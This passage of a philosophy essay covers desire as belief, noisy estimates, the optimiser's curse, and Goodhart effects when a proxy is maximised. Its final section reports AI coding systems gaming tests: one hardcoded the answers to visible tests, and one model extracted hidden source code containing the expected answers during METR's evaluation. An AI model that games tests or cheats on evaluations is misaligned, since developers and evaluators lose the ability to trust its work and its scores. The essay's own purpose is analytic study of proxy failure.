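- Your new confidence in Å given *A* is (*C*(*A* and Å) ÷ *k*) ÷ (*C*(*A*) ÷ *k*). The *k*s cancel, and this leaves the old *C*(Å | *A*), which was *g*.

The two numbers differ, so *A* and Å are no longer independent. But assumptions 1 and 2 require them to be independent after the conversation as well as before, so the three assumptions can't all be true.

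The table shows what happens if you begin with a confidence of 1/2 in each proposition.

| | Before the colleague speaks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *A* but not Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Å but not *A* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| Confidence in Å | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Confidence in Å given *A* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After the conversation you should want Meane's appointment to degree 2/3. If you then heard that he got the job, you would have to want it only to degree 1/2, which breaks assumption 2. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use a different piece of news. Suppose you learn that *A* and Å aren't both true, perhaps because this committee never makes a good appointment. Your confidence in Å falls to 1/3, and your confidence in Å given *A* falls to 0.

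The proof applies only to people who are uncertain about what is good. If *g* is 0 or 1, the colleague's remark doesn't change it, and independence still holds. Lewis's result therefore concerns how strongly an uncertain person should want things. It doesn't rule out preferences that match value, or a person who knows what is good and wants exactly that.

### Should learning that something is true change how much we want it?

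Few philosophers want to give up conditionalisation, so of the three assumptions, defenders of desire as belief have examined Invariance closely. Lewis argued for it by considering possibilities so specific that they settle everything, including what is good, so that we can value one without consulting our own opinions about goodness. He imagines that pain is the only good and that we are all about to be in excruciating pain for ever. He values this possibility highly, since by hypothesis it is good. His belief that pain isn't good makes him almost certain that the possibility isn't actual, but doesn't change how he values it.

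Bradley and List think Invariance is plausible only when facts and values are uncorrelated. If you trust the committee's judgement, the news that it chose Meane is evidence that he was a good choice, so it can reasonably change how you feel about his appointment. They also show that desire as belief and Invariance are consistent if we restrict them to plain facts, make these facts independent of all claims about value, and let people learn only plain facts. The cynical colleague tells you something that mixes fact and value, so this restriction excludes it. But people often learn such things, and the view then needs another defence.

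In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject Invariance for a further reason. Lewis worked within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which on its usual interpretation measures a desire by how welcome the news of its satisfaction would be. News of something you already knew has a value of 0. Suppose survival is better than death by 1,000 units, and you are 99.9 per cent sure of surviving the day. The news that you will survive then has a value of 1 and the news that you won't has a value of −999, because 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−999) = 0. If you were 50 per cent sure, the values would be 500 and −500. As you become certain of surviving, the value of the news that you will survive falls to 0, so Invariance is false on this measure.

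An objective theorist can accept that the value of survival depends on how likely it is, because survival ranks above death by the same 1,000 units in both cases. Only the zero point has moved, as it does when we switch from Celsius to kelvins. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the order of possible worlds can match an objective order of betterness while the numbers for less specific propositions vary with a person's beliefs. The isomorphism thesis requires only that the orders match.

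Some philosophers have tried to avoid Lewis's result by using causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about instead of by what it is evidence for. In *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) argues that Lewis's argument returns on some formulations of this approach, and that the formulation that blocks it has other problems.

### Conditional belief and degrees of goodness

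Huw Price had already proposed a different repair in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), on which *V*(*A*) should equal *C*(Å | *A*), your confidence that Meane's appointment would be good *given that it happens*. This confidence already takes into account anything you would learn from the news of his appointment, so hearing the news doesn't change it. In the table, it is 1/2 both before and after the colleague speaks, so your desire stays the same.

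Lewis replied in 1996 that this turns into a much stronger view. Consider a possibility that settles everything, including whether it is good. If we suppose it is actual, our confidence that it is good must be 1 or 0, so by Price's formula we desire it to degree 1 or 0. Let *G* be the proposition that one of the possibilities with a value of 1 is actual. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of anything less specific is the average value of the possibilities it covers, weighted by how likely each is given that thing. Since those values are all ones and zeros, their weighted average is the probability of a one, so *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G* | *A*). You should therefore want Meane's appointment to the degree that you think the world is likely to be good if Meane is appointed, and if *G* is the same for everyone, rational people who share your beliefs should want it exactly as much.

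Lewis complained that this leaves no room for equally rational and well-informed people to want different things. But a defender of the isomorphism thesis won't regard that as a fault, since the thesis would lead us to expect it. Campbell (2017) points out in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis called the strong view comparatively unproblematic and didn't try to refute it. Campbell also notes that *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G* | *A*) can mean either that there is one standard *G* for everybody or that each person may have a different *G*. So the formula alone doesn't determine whether fitting preferences are the same for everyone.

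Campbell thinks that Lewis's proof also fails against the original view. Let *H* be the proposition that something good obtains. It would certainly be good for something good to obtain, so desire as belief gives *H* a value of 1 and not-*H* a value of 0. The value of a trivial truth is *C*(*H*) when averaged over *H* and not-*H*, and *V*(*A*) × *C*(*A*) + *V*(not-*A*) × *C*(not-*A*) when averaged over *A* and not-*A*, so these two expressions must be equal. If we suppose that *A* is true, the first becomes *C*(*H* | *A*) and the second becomes *V*(*A*). Desire as belief equates *V*(*A*) with *C*(Å), so *C*(Å) = *C*(*H* | *A*). Campbell concludes that Lewis was wrong to treat *A* and Å as logically independent.

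This doesn't seem to rescue desire as belief. If Å is an ordinary proposition, you can have some confidence in each of the four combinations in the table, which is all the proof needs. Lewis also argued in 1976 that no proposition can always have a probability equal to a given conditional probability, as Campbell's Å would. Campbell replies that this is a different and controversial argument. But if Lewis's argument is right, desire as belief requires a proposition that can't exist.

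A simpler objection to all these versions is that your confidence that something is good doesn't measure how good it is. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two of your friends have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save either one, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. But you can't be twice as confident that saving both would be good. If you are 90 per cent sure about one friend and 95 per cent sure about both, these versions imply that you should want both saved only about 5 per cent more than you want one saved. This is absurd, since after rescuing one friend you would still go to great lengths to rescue the other.

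Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids the problem by counting degrees of goodness. Let *G*ᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. A rational person's desire for *A* is then

*V*(*A*) = the sum, over every degree *i*, of *i* × *C*(*G*ᵢ | *A*).

Saving two friends can now be twice as desirable as saving one. If we count only the patient's health, the formula also gives the doctor the right preferences, since her desire to give B is 100 × 0.5 + (−400) × 0.5 = −150 and her desire to give A is 60. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept the formula, though they can still disagree about whether people's desires determine how good the world is. Preference-satisfaction theorists and objective theorists disagree about the same question.

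If we measure goodness on a fixed scale, learning that *A* is true doesn't change any *C*(*G*ᵢ | *A*), so Broome's formula satisfies Invariance and Lewis's proof doesn't apply. If we use Jeffrey's measure, where the zero point moves, Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the propositions *G*ᵢ have to change their content as people learn things. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Ittay Nissan-Rozen proves that Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. But the thesis does agree with what most people would want the doctor to do.

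### When "good" depends on the person

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it keeps the meaning of "*A* is good" fixed while your beliefs change. Suppose, as one kind of subjectivist holds, that when you call something good you mean that you approve of it. A change in your attitudes then changes the conditions under which "Meane's appointment is good" is true. So after the colleague speaks, your desire has to equal the probability of a different proposition, and the proof no longer shows that the desire and the probability come to differ.

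Lewis had foreseen this and thought it too easy. If we may pick a new proposition every time someone's beliefs change, we can nearly always find one with the right probability, but we have no reason to think it is about what is objectively good. Disagreement raises another familiar difficulty. If I say that Meane's appointment is good and you say that it isn't, and each of us is only reporting an attitude, we haven't contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who expect to share attitudes can treat a difference as a sign that someone has gone wrong, and so still have something to discuss.

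Their proposal is more convincing for "right" than for "good". Suppose the right act is the one with the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs. "Giving A is right" is then true of the doctor now, but will be false once she learns that B is the cure, even though the drugs haven't changed. So her desires can keep matching her beliefs about which act is right. It is much harder to say the same about value simpliciter, which is agent-neutral, because learning that B is the cure doesn't make B any better.

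### Shrinking a noisy score

Broome holds that what a person should want depends on how good she expects things to be. These expectations often come from imperfect measurements, which are tempting to take at face value. Suppose Tammy wants to give money to one of two conservation projects, a hatchery or a reserve. An assessor has scored each for the good it would do, but rushed some of the assessments.

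We can model this by supposing that the true values of such projects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and variance *t*. This is the prior, Tammy's view before she sees any scores. A score *s* is a project's true value plus random noise, which is also normal, with mean 0 and variance *n*. After seeing the score, she should expect the project's value to be

*m* + (*t* ÷ (*t* + *n*)) × (*s* − *m*).

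This follows from Bayes's theorem, which makes the probability of a true value *v*, given the score *s*, proportional to the prior probability of *v* times the probability of noise of size *s* − *v*. For normal distributions, this product is proportional to exp[−(*v* − *m*)² ÷ 2*t* − (*s* − *v*)² ÷ 2*n*]. The exponent is quadratic in *v*, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. The slope is zero there, so (*v* − *m*) ÷ *t* = (*s* − *v*) ÷ *n*. Solving for *v* gives the formula.

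The fraction *t* ÷ (*t* + *n*) is between 0 and 1, so the estimate lies between the average project's value and the score. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The noisier the score, the smaller the fraction and the closer the estimate is to the average.

Suppose first that the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise has variance 1 for both projects. The fraction is 1/2. If the hatchery scores 10 and the reserve 6, their expected values are 5 and 3. Tammy prefers the right project even if she takes the scores at face value, but she thinks the hatchery is 4 better when she should expect it to be 2 better. When the prior and the noise are the same for every project, shrinkage keeps the order of the preferences and changes only their strength.

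Now suppose that the assessor spent only an afternoon at the hatchery, so the noise in its score has variance 4.

| Project | Score | Noise variance | Fraction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchery | 10 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |
| Reserve | 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |

The order has reversed, so if Tammy goes by the raw scores, she prefers the project with the lower expected value given her evidence. The same thing can happen when she compares a score with a value she knows exactly. If a third project is certain to be worth 4, she should prefer it to the reserve, even though the reserve's score is higher.

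Whether the order reverses depends on the prior. If the true values of projects have a variance of 16, high scores are less surprising, and the expected values are 10 × 16/20 = 8 for the hatchery and 6 × 16/17, or about 5.6, for the reserve. The expected values are equal when the prior variance is 3.5. So two people who have seen the same scores may have opposite preferences that are both perspectivally fitting, if they have different evidence about how much projects usually vary in value. Objectively, it is fitting for both to prefer whichever project is actually better, which could still be the hatchery.

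If Oddie is right that desires are appearances of value, similar reasoning may apply to them. Someone whose sudden enthusiasms rarely last should give them less weight than a milder preference that has been reliable for years, and this can change which of two things she ought to prefer.

### The optimiser's curse

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, the simplest of the four kinds of Goodhart effect they distinguish. In their model, as in Tammy's case, the measure is the goal plus normally distributed noise. A very high score is usually due partly to high value and partly to luck, so anyone who selects for the score also selects for luck. They hold that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. The gap between score and value is unavoidable, but someone who knows how noisy the scores are can predict the gap and allow for it.

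In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described the consequence for decision-makers, which they called the optimiser's curse. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average disappoint. Suppose two projects are both really worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The higher estimate is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and is otherwise 1. Its average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, so if Tammy chooses the project with the higher estimate, she should expect to be disappointed by half a unit. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With ten such projects, the highest estimate is −1 only once in 1,024 times, and its average is about 0.998.

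Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates before choosing. If Tammy's prior is accurate, projects that she estimates at 3 after shrinkage are worth 3 on average, even when she selects them because 3 was the highest estimate. She will still sometimes be disappointed, but pleasant surprises will balance the disappointments. This is not guaranteed if her prior is poor.

In this model, a project with a higher score always has a higher expected value, although with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, each extra point raises the expected value by only a fifth of a unit. If random errors in the step count had been the only problem with the couple's Fitbits, more steps would still have been better on average, but the couple gave up the opera and dinner with friends to get them.

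## How maximising a proxy lowers value

When Tammy compared equally noisy projects, the one with the highest score was still her best bet, but this depends on the kind of noise. A quantity has heavy tails if values very far from the average are fairly common. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting for ever higher scores keeps helping if the goal has heavier tails than the error in the score. If the error's tails are heavier, the most extreme scores come mainly from extreme errors, so selecting harder becomes useless and sometimes harmful.

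### Extremes, interventions and opponents

Besides noise, Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways in which optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the first, which they call extremal, someone selects for very high values of the proxy, where the relationship may not hold because people usually learn it from ordinary cases. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers allowed for. Someone who has learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a violent storm. Health may also rise steadily with step counts among people who walk between 3,000 and 8,000 steps a day, but we can infer little from this about someone who walks 40,000.

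In causal Goodhart, what we do to raise the proxy breaks its relationship with value. Suppose a company builds windmills in an unusually windy valley. If it builds enough of them, they slow the wind, and earlier wind measurements no longer predict how much power the company will get. This can happen even if the company understood the valley correctly beforehand.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Goodhart himself explained his law partly in this way.

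The case of the couple with the Fitbits doesn't fall neatly into any of these categories. Nobody was trying to exploit them, and walking didn't change what a step was worth. But walking left them less time for the opera, and the Fitbits counted only their steps.

### What happens to omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this kind of competition. They consider a designer who can't write down everything she cares about, and so gives an AI system a simpler goal. Neth uses their model for proxies in general. It has four parts:

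- A *state* of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as how much happiness and how much beauty there is. Each feature has a lower bound.
- *True utility* depends on every feature, and rises if one of them rises while the others stay the same.
- *Proxy utility* depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of those.
- *Cost* rises with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit.

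Utility and cost are continuous, so a small enough change in the features makes only a small difference to either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an optimiser settles in a state where proxy utility is as high as possible, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the optimiser settles in a state where some omitted feature is above its lower bound.
2. Lower that feature slightly. Proxy utility stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the feature, but the cost falls.
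3. The cost is now below the limit, so there is room to raise one of the included features slightly.
4. This raises proxy utility, which therefore wasn't as high as possible. That contradicts the supposition.

In Neth's example there are two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20. Each extra unit of happiness therefore uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before, and the same goes for beauty. Value is highest when the two are equal, because otherwise we could give up a little of the more plentiful one and gain more of the other. So 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, and the total value is about 6.64.

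Now suppose we can't measure beauty and maximise happiness alone. If we lower beauty, *y*, from 3.32 to 3, 2ʸ falls from 10 to 8, so 2ˣ can rise to 12, which raises happiness, *x*, to about 3.58. We can keep doing this until *y* = 0. Then 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25.

The proof doesn't rely on true utility, so it also applies to someone who cares only about health and pursues a high step count because the two usually go together. Neth suggests that this helps explain why such correlations disappear when people optimise for the proxy. But the proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees something the optimiser can use, such as time, money or effort, so the theorem covers only goods that compete for the same resources. If walking helps a man sleep, sleeping worse won't get him more steps, and pursuing steps needn't ruin his sleep.

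Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below 0, the best result is 5 of each, which totals 20. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which totals about 14.14. In their simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

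### When the result is worse

The theorem doesn't show that driving the omitted features to their minimum is bad. Suppose the limit in Neth's example were *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and value were *x* + 2*y*. Someone who maximised beauty alone would end with 5 units of beauty and no happiness. This is also the best feasible state, because a unit of beauty uses up no more of the limit than a unit of happiness and adds twice as much value.

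Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that reach a given level of utility and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds. For every level, this set must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend for ever in any direction. Roughly, if we change the world far enough in any direction, it either breaks the cost limit or becomes bad. The original version of Neth's example satisfies the condition. However little beauty there is, *x* can't exceed about 4.32, because 2ˣ can't exceed 20. So if we keep giving up beauty for happiness, the total eventually falls below any level we choose.

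They prove that Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For any level of utility, however low, pursuing the proxy eventually brings true utility to or below that level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −100, for example, someone who maximised happiness would end with a total of about −95.7.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way. It shows what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be. If beauty can't fall below 0, maximising happiness ends at a total of 4.25. That is a loss if we start with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if we start with 2 of each, for a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why pursuing the proxy lowers the total in the first case and raises it in the second.

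He also thinks it is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a minimum. If utility can't fall below some level, every state reaches that level, including those with less and less beauty without end, so the set isn't compact. But there may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and such a limit wouldn't prevent proxy failure. We could replace *x* + *y* in the example with a function that rises with *x* + *y* but always stays between 0 and 1. The same states would be best, and maximising happiness would still lead away from them.

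Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where true utility is as high as possible, some omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

If Minimal Balance holds, the state that maximises the proxy isn't the best one, because it leaves all the omitted features at their lower bounds. If Actual Balance holds, that state is also worse than the starting state. Starting with 3 units of each feature satisfies both conditions, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but starting with 2 units of each satisfies only Minimal Balance.

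The conditions also differ in how much they assume about the measurement of value.

| Condition | What follows if we maximise an incomplete proxy | Changes to the utility function that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Unlimited harm, if lower bounds are low enough | Positive affine transformations |
| Minimal Balance | We miss the best state | Any that keep the same states best |
| Actual Balance | We end up worse off than at the start | Any that keep the order of states |

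Actual Balance therefore requires only an order of value, as does the isomorphism thesis. But we can't work out from an order how much worse things will be. One function of the kind just described turns *x* + *y* = 6 into about 0.998 and *x* + *y* = 4.25 into about 0.986. Maximising happiness still makes things worse, but apparently by very little.

Given the theorem, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the proxy will do harm. The condition is useful because we can often judge whether it holds without predicting what the optimiser will do. For example, the couple's holiday would probably be worse than it was at the start if it had no art, however many steps they took. In a famine, however, maximising calories alone may do a great deal of good, because people have so little else to lose. Neth defends the condition by suggesting that the world is usually at least somewhat balanced,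 but this is less plausible where things are going very badly.

The theorem also covers only where an optimiser ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Suppose we start with 3 units each of happiness and beauty. Happiness can rise to 3.58 without any loss of beauty, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, more happiness means less beauty. The total is back to 6 at 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, and it then falls to 4.25. So someone who optimises the proxy a little may do better than someone who never uses it.

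If value has at least a cardinal measure, we can also decide whether something better than a proxy is worth what we would give up to get it. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the value of the best state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. In the example this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If we would give up less value than that to find out how to measure beauty, we should do so instead of maximising happiness.

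### A wrong weight or a missing feature

People sometimes know everything that matters but not how much each thing matters. Neth mentions proxies that include every feature but weigh them wrongly. He doesn't pursue them, but we can do so with his example. Suppose the proxy is *x* + *wy*, where the correct value of *w* is 1. Where this proxy is highest, the last bit of beauty costs *w* times as much as the last bit of happiness, so 2ʸ = *w* × 2ˣ. Since the two costs add up to 20, 2ˣ = 20 ÷ (1 + *w*).

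| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving beauty half its proper weight is a large mistake, but it reduces value by less than 3 per cent, whereas omitting beauty reduces it by more than a third. As we pursue happiness, further gains become so hard to achieve that even someone who cares too little about beauty will choose a good deal of beauty instead.

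But including a feature isn't always enough. If beauty's weight is below a quarter, we end up worse off than if we had stayed at 3 units of each. If it is below 1/19, we buy no beauty at all, just as if we had omitted it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives a condition under which a proxy that depends on every feature can still be catastrophic.

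The shape of the limit matters too. Suppose that *x* + *y* may not exceed 10, so that each unit of happiness costs exactly one unit of beauty however much we already have. Happiness is worth 1.01 per unit and beauty 1. The best state, worth 10.1, has 10 units of happiness and no beauty. If we mistakenly value beauty at 1.02, an error of 2 per cent, we choose 10 units of beauty and no happiness.

This flip lowers value by only 0.1, because the two states are almost equally good. But the loss can be much larger if the proxy was far from the truth to begin with. Suppose the true value of happiness is 1 and that of beauty is 2. If a proxy puts beauty at 1.01, we choose only beauty and get a value of 20, the same as if we had used the true values. Lowering the proxy's figure slightly, to 0.99, leads us to choose only happiness, which halves the value to 10.

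*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same thing in programs that learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The possible patterns of behaviour form a shape with flat sides and corners, and reward rises steadily in one direction across it, so there is always a best pattern at a corner. If we gradually turn the proxy's direction away from the true one, the corner that scores best on the proxy stays the same for a while, and then the program switches abruptly to a different corner.

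### How close a match a maximiser needs

A maximiser who knows the outcome of every option can often use a proxy that is wrong about most of them, since she only needs the option it ranks highest to be one of the best. Ranking the second-best option last makes no difference while the best option is available. But if she doesn't know which options she will have, any error in the order might matter, because she might have to choose between just the two options that the proxy misorders. To be sure of choosing well from every possible set of options, she needs preferences that rank them in order of value.

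If she can accept a small loss, she can also accept small errors in the proxy. Suppose the proxy never misstates the value of any available option by more than *d*. Then the option she chooses is at most 2*d* worse than the best one. The chosen option's true value is at least its score minus *d*, its score is at least as high as the best option's score, and the best option's score is at least that option's true value minus *d*. This is why the 2 per cent error about beauty did so little harm.

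This guarantee holds only if the proxy's error is small for every available option, including those nobody has tried. A proxy can be exactly right about nearly all the options and still lead to a bad choice when maximised. Cross and colleagues imagine a system that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are approaching. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight on, and 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, which delays it. If both turn, they crash, and people rate this 0. Maximising a proxy that matches the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1 would crash the trains, even though the proxy is right about three quarters of the options.

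They prove that if people don't rate any state as perfect, any test that permits an error about a single state will let through some catastrophic proxy, meaning one whose pursuit leads to the worst state. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right about 1,023 of them, over 99.9 per cent, and still be catastrophic. They also consider a continuous world, where the test allows small errors everywhere and large errors in a small share of cases. Catastrophic proxies pass this test however small that share is.

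These results show that a catastrophic proxy could pass, but not that one is likely to. If errors were random and usually modest, few proxies would give their highest score to the worst outcome. But a maximiser chooses whichever option scores highest, so if the proxy greatly overrates a bad option, she will choose it. People who check a proxy mostly against everyday cases will probably miss such an error.

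An agent's capability also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent who maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law, which says that for any amount of information, a sufficiently constrained agent would improve on the status quo by maximising some proxy. The example of happiness and beauty showed this on a small scale, since pursuing happiness helped until it began to use up the beauty.

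### Changing the proxy and stopping early

Since a proxy can be a good guide for a while, we might replace it before it stops being one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest choosing the proxy's features by their *sensitivity*, the value we gain from raising a feature relative to the extra cost. With 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a little more beauty costs a quarter as much as the same amount of happiness, so beauty is four times as sensitive, and we should switch from maximising happiness to maximising beauty. As beauty rises and happiness falls, the two sensitivities approach each other, and they are equal at the best point. If we kept maximising beauty past that point, we would end with 4.25 units of beauty and no happiness, so we have to notice when we reach it.

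They prove that this works for a while from any starting point, if the proxy consists of the most sensitive features and the optimiser wastes nothing. Without the second assumption, an optimiser might destroy a lot of beauty for a little happiness, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. The optimiser also mustn't change the world faster than people can react. Another remedy is to hold fixed every feature the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If we combine the two remedies and always let the optimiser trade the least sensitive features for the most sensitive, it approaches the best state.

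Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. To calculate sensitivities, we would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and if we could do that, we would hardly need a proxy. Holding a feature fixed is also difficult if we can't measure it. The convergence proof also assumes Compactness, which he has already rejected.

He suggests that we "chill optimization" by maximising the best proxy we can think of until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires us to know only whether value is rising or falling. The man who reviewed his Fitbit target after a few months was doing something like this. He could tell whether he was happier, even though he couldn't have said how many steps an evening with friends was worth.

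Even knowing when to stop maximising the proxy can be hard. The harm may come long after the decision, as when a department rewards its staff for publishing many papers and finds years later that it has lost its best researchers. Things may also be getting worse for some other reason, such as a recession, in which case stopping would add to the damage. And if the optimiser is an AI system, it has to let us switch it off. Neth regards stopping in time as an easier problem than finding a perfect proxy, though not a solved one.

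Karwowski and colleagues have a stopping rule that doesn't require us to observe true value. We need to know only the largest possible angle between the proxy's direction and the true one. Suppose that angle is at most 30 degrees. The program first moves straight in the proxy's direction, so value rises. When it reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and move along the edge. As long as it has turned by less than 60 degrees, it is moving at less than 90 degrees to the true direction, so value is still rising. Once it has turned further, value might be falling, so we stop.

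They tested this in simulations of many simple environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases without the rule and in none with it, but with the rule the programs lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the available reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops early enough to be safe for every true goal within the permitted angle, and for most of those goals it would have been better to carry on. The rule is therefore most attractive where a fall in value would be disastrous. It also fails if the true goal is further from the proxy than we thought.

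### Measured cases

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) try a different remedy, keeping an AI system close to behaviour we already know. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true goal when people or programs behave as usual. They call a proxy hackable if maximising it serves the true goal less well than the usual behaviour did.

One of their simulations has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true goal is to reduce everyone's total travelling time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with a lower total travelling time. But the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads on to the motorway, so that cars already on it could go faster while those on the slip roads waited indefinitely. This is extremal Goodhart, because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so nobody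 had seen how average speed relates to travelling time when cars do that.

Two other simulations involve managing a pandemic and giving insulin to patients with diabetes. The proxy in the first omits the political cost of restrictions, and the proxy in the second puts too much emphasis on the price of insulin. The table shows the median score on the true goal. All scores are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

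| What the system did | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaved as usual | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Maximised the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Maximised the proxy while staying near usual behaviour | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Maximised the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In all three cases, maximising the proxy was much worse than continuing as before. Adding a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour led to an improvement with the same proxies, large for traffic and insulin and small for the pandemic.

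Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and goal under usual behaviour, and let *D* measure how far the new behaviour departs from it (*D* is the square root of a quantity called the chi-squared divergence). If we measure gains in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

(proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × *D*) ÷ *r*.

With a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.6. If the proxy has risen by 1 and *D* is also 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If *D* is 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so value may have fallen. The same gain in the proxy is therefore better evidence of a real gain if the system achieved it by more familiar means. However, the experimental results in the table are for the penalty strength that did best by the true goal. Someone who couldn't measure the true goal would have to choose the strength in some other way.

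More recent evidence comes from AI systems that write software. Developers often can't read all the code these systems write, so they rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave systems 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that checked features one at a time. A second, hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the written instructions required. The systems passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. One system, asked to write a compiler, instead produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

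The gap between the two scores tended to be wider on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the systems more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may be lack of skill. A system can try to make the features work together and fail. This would fit their finding that more capable models had smaller gaps, whereas we would expect larger ones if greater power always made a proxy less reliable. A gap also shows only that the visible score overstates the program's quality. Proxy failure in the strict sense requires the program to get worse as the system pursues a higher score, and a widening gap alone doesn't show that.

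Systems also differ in how often they exploit a measure. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploitation rates from 0 per cent, for two of Anthropic's Claude models, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models still succeeded at over 86 per cent of their tasks, which is some evidence that a system can score well without exploiting flaws in the measure.

Exploiting a measure can make it almost useless to the people who rely on it. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon, a proxy for its capability, is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any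 other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

The result depends on how METR counts those attempts. If it counts them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because hardly any data remain for some of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. To judge what the model could do, it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI.

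## What a proxy stands in for when value depends on preferences

A proxy can fail only if there is something it was supposed to measure. Neth calls that target true utility, and lets it stand for moral, aesthetic or prudential value because his results hold for any of them. But people who disagree about what value is will also disagree about which measures are proxies. An objective theorist may regard people's preferences as a proxy for what is good, as the step count is for health, while a preference-satisfaction theorist regards at least some preferences as the target.

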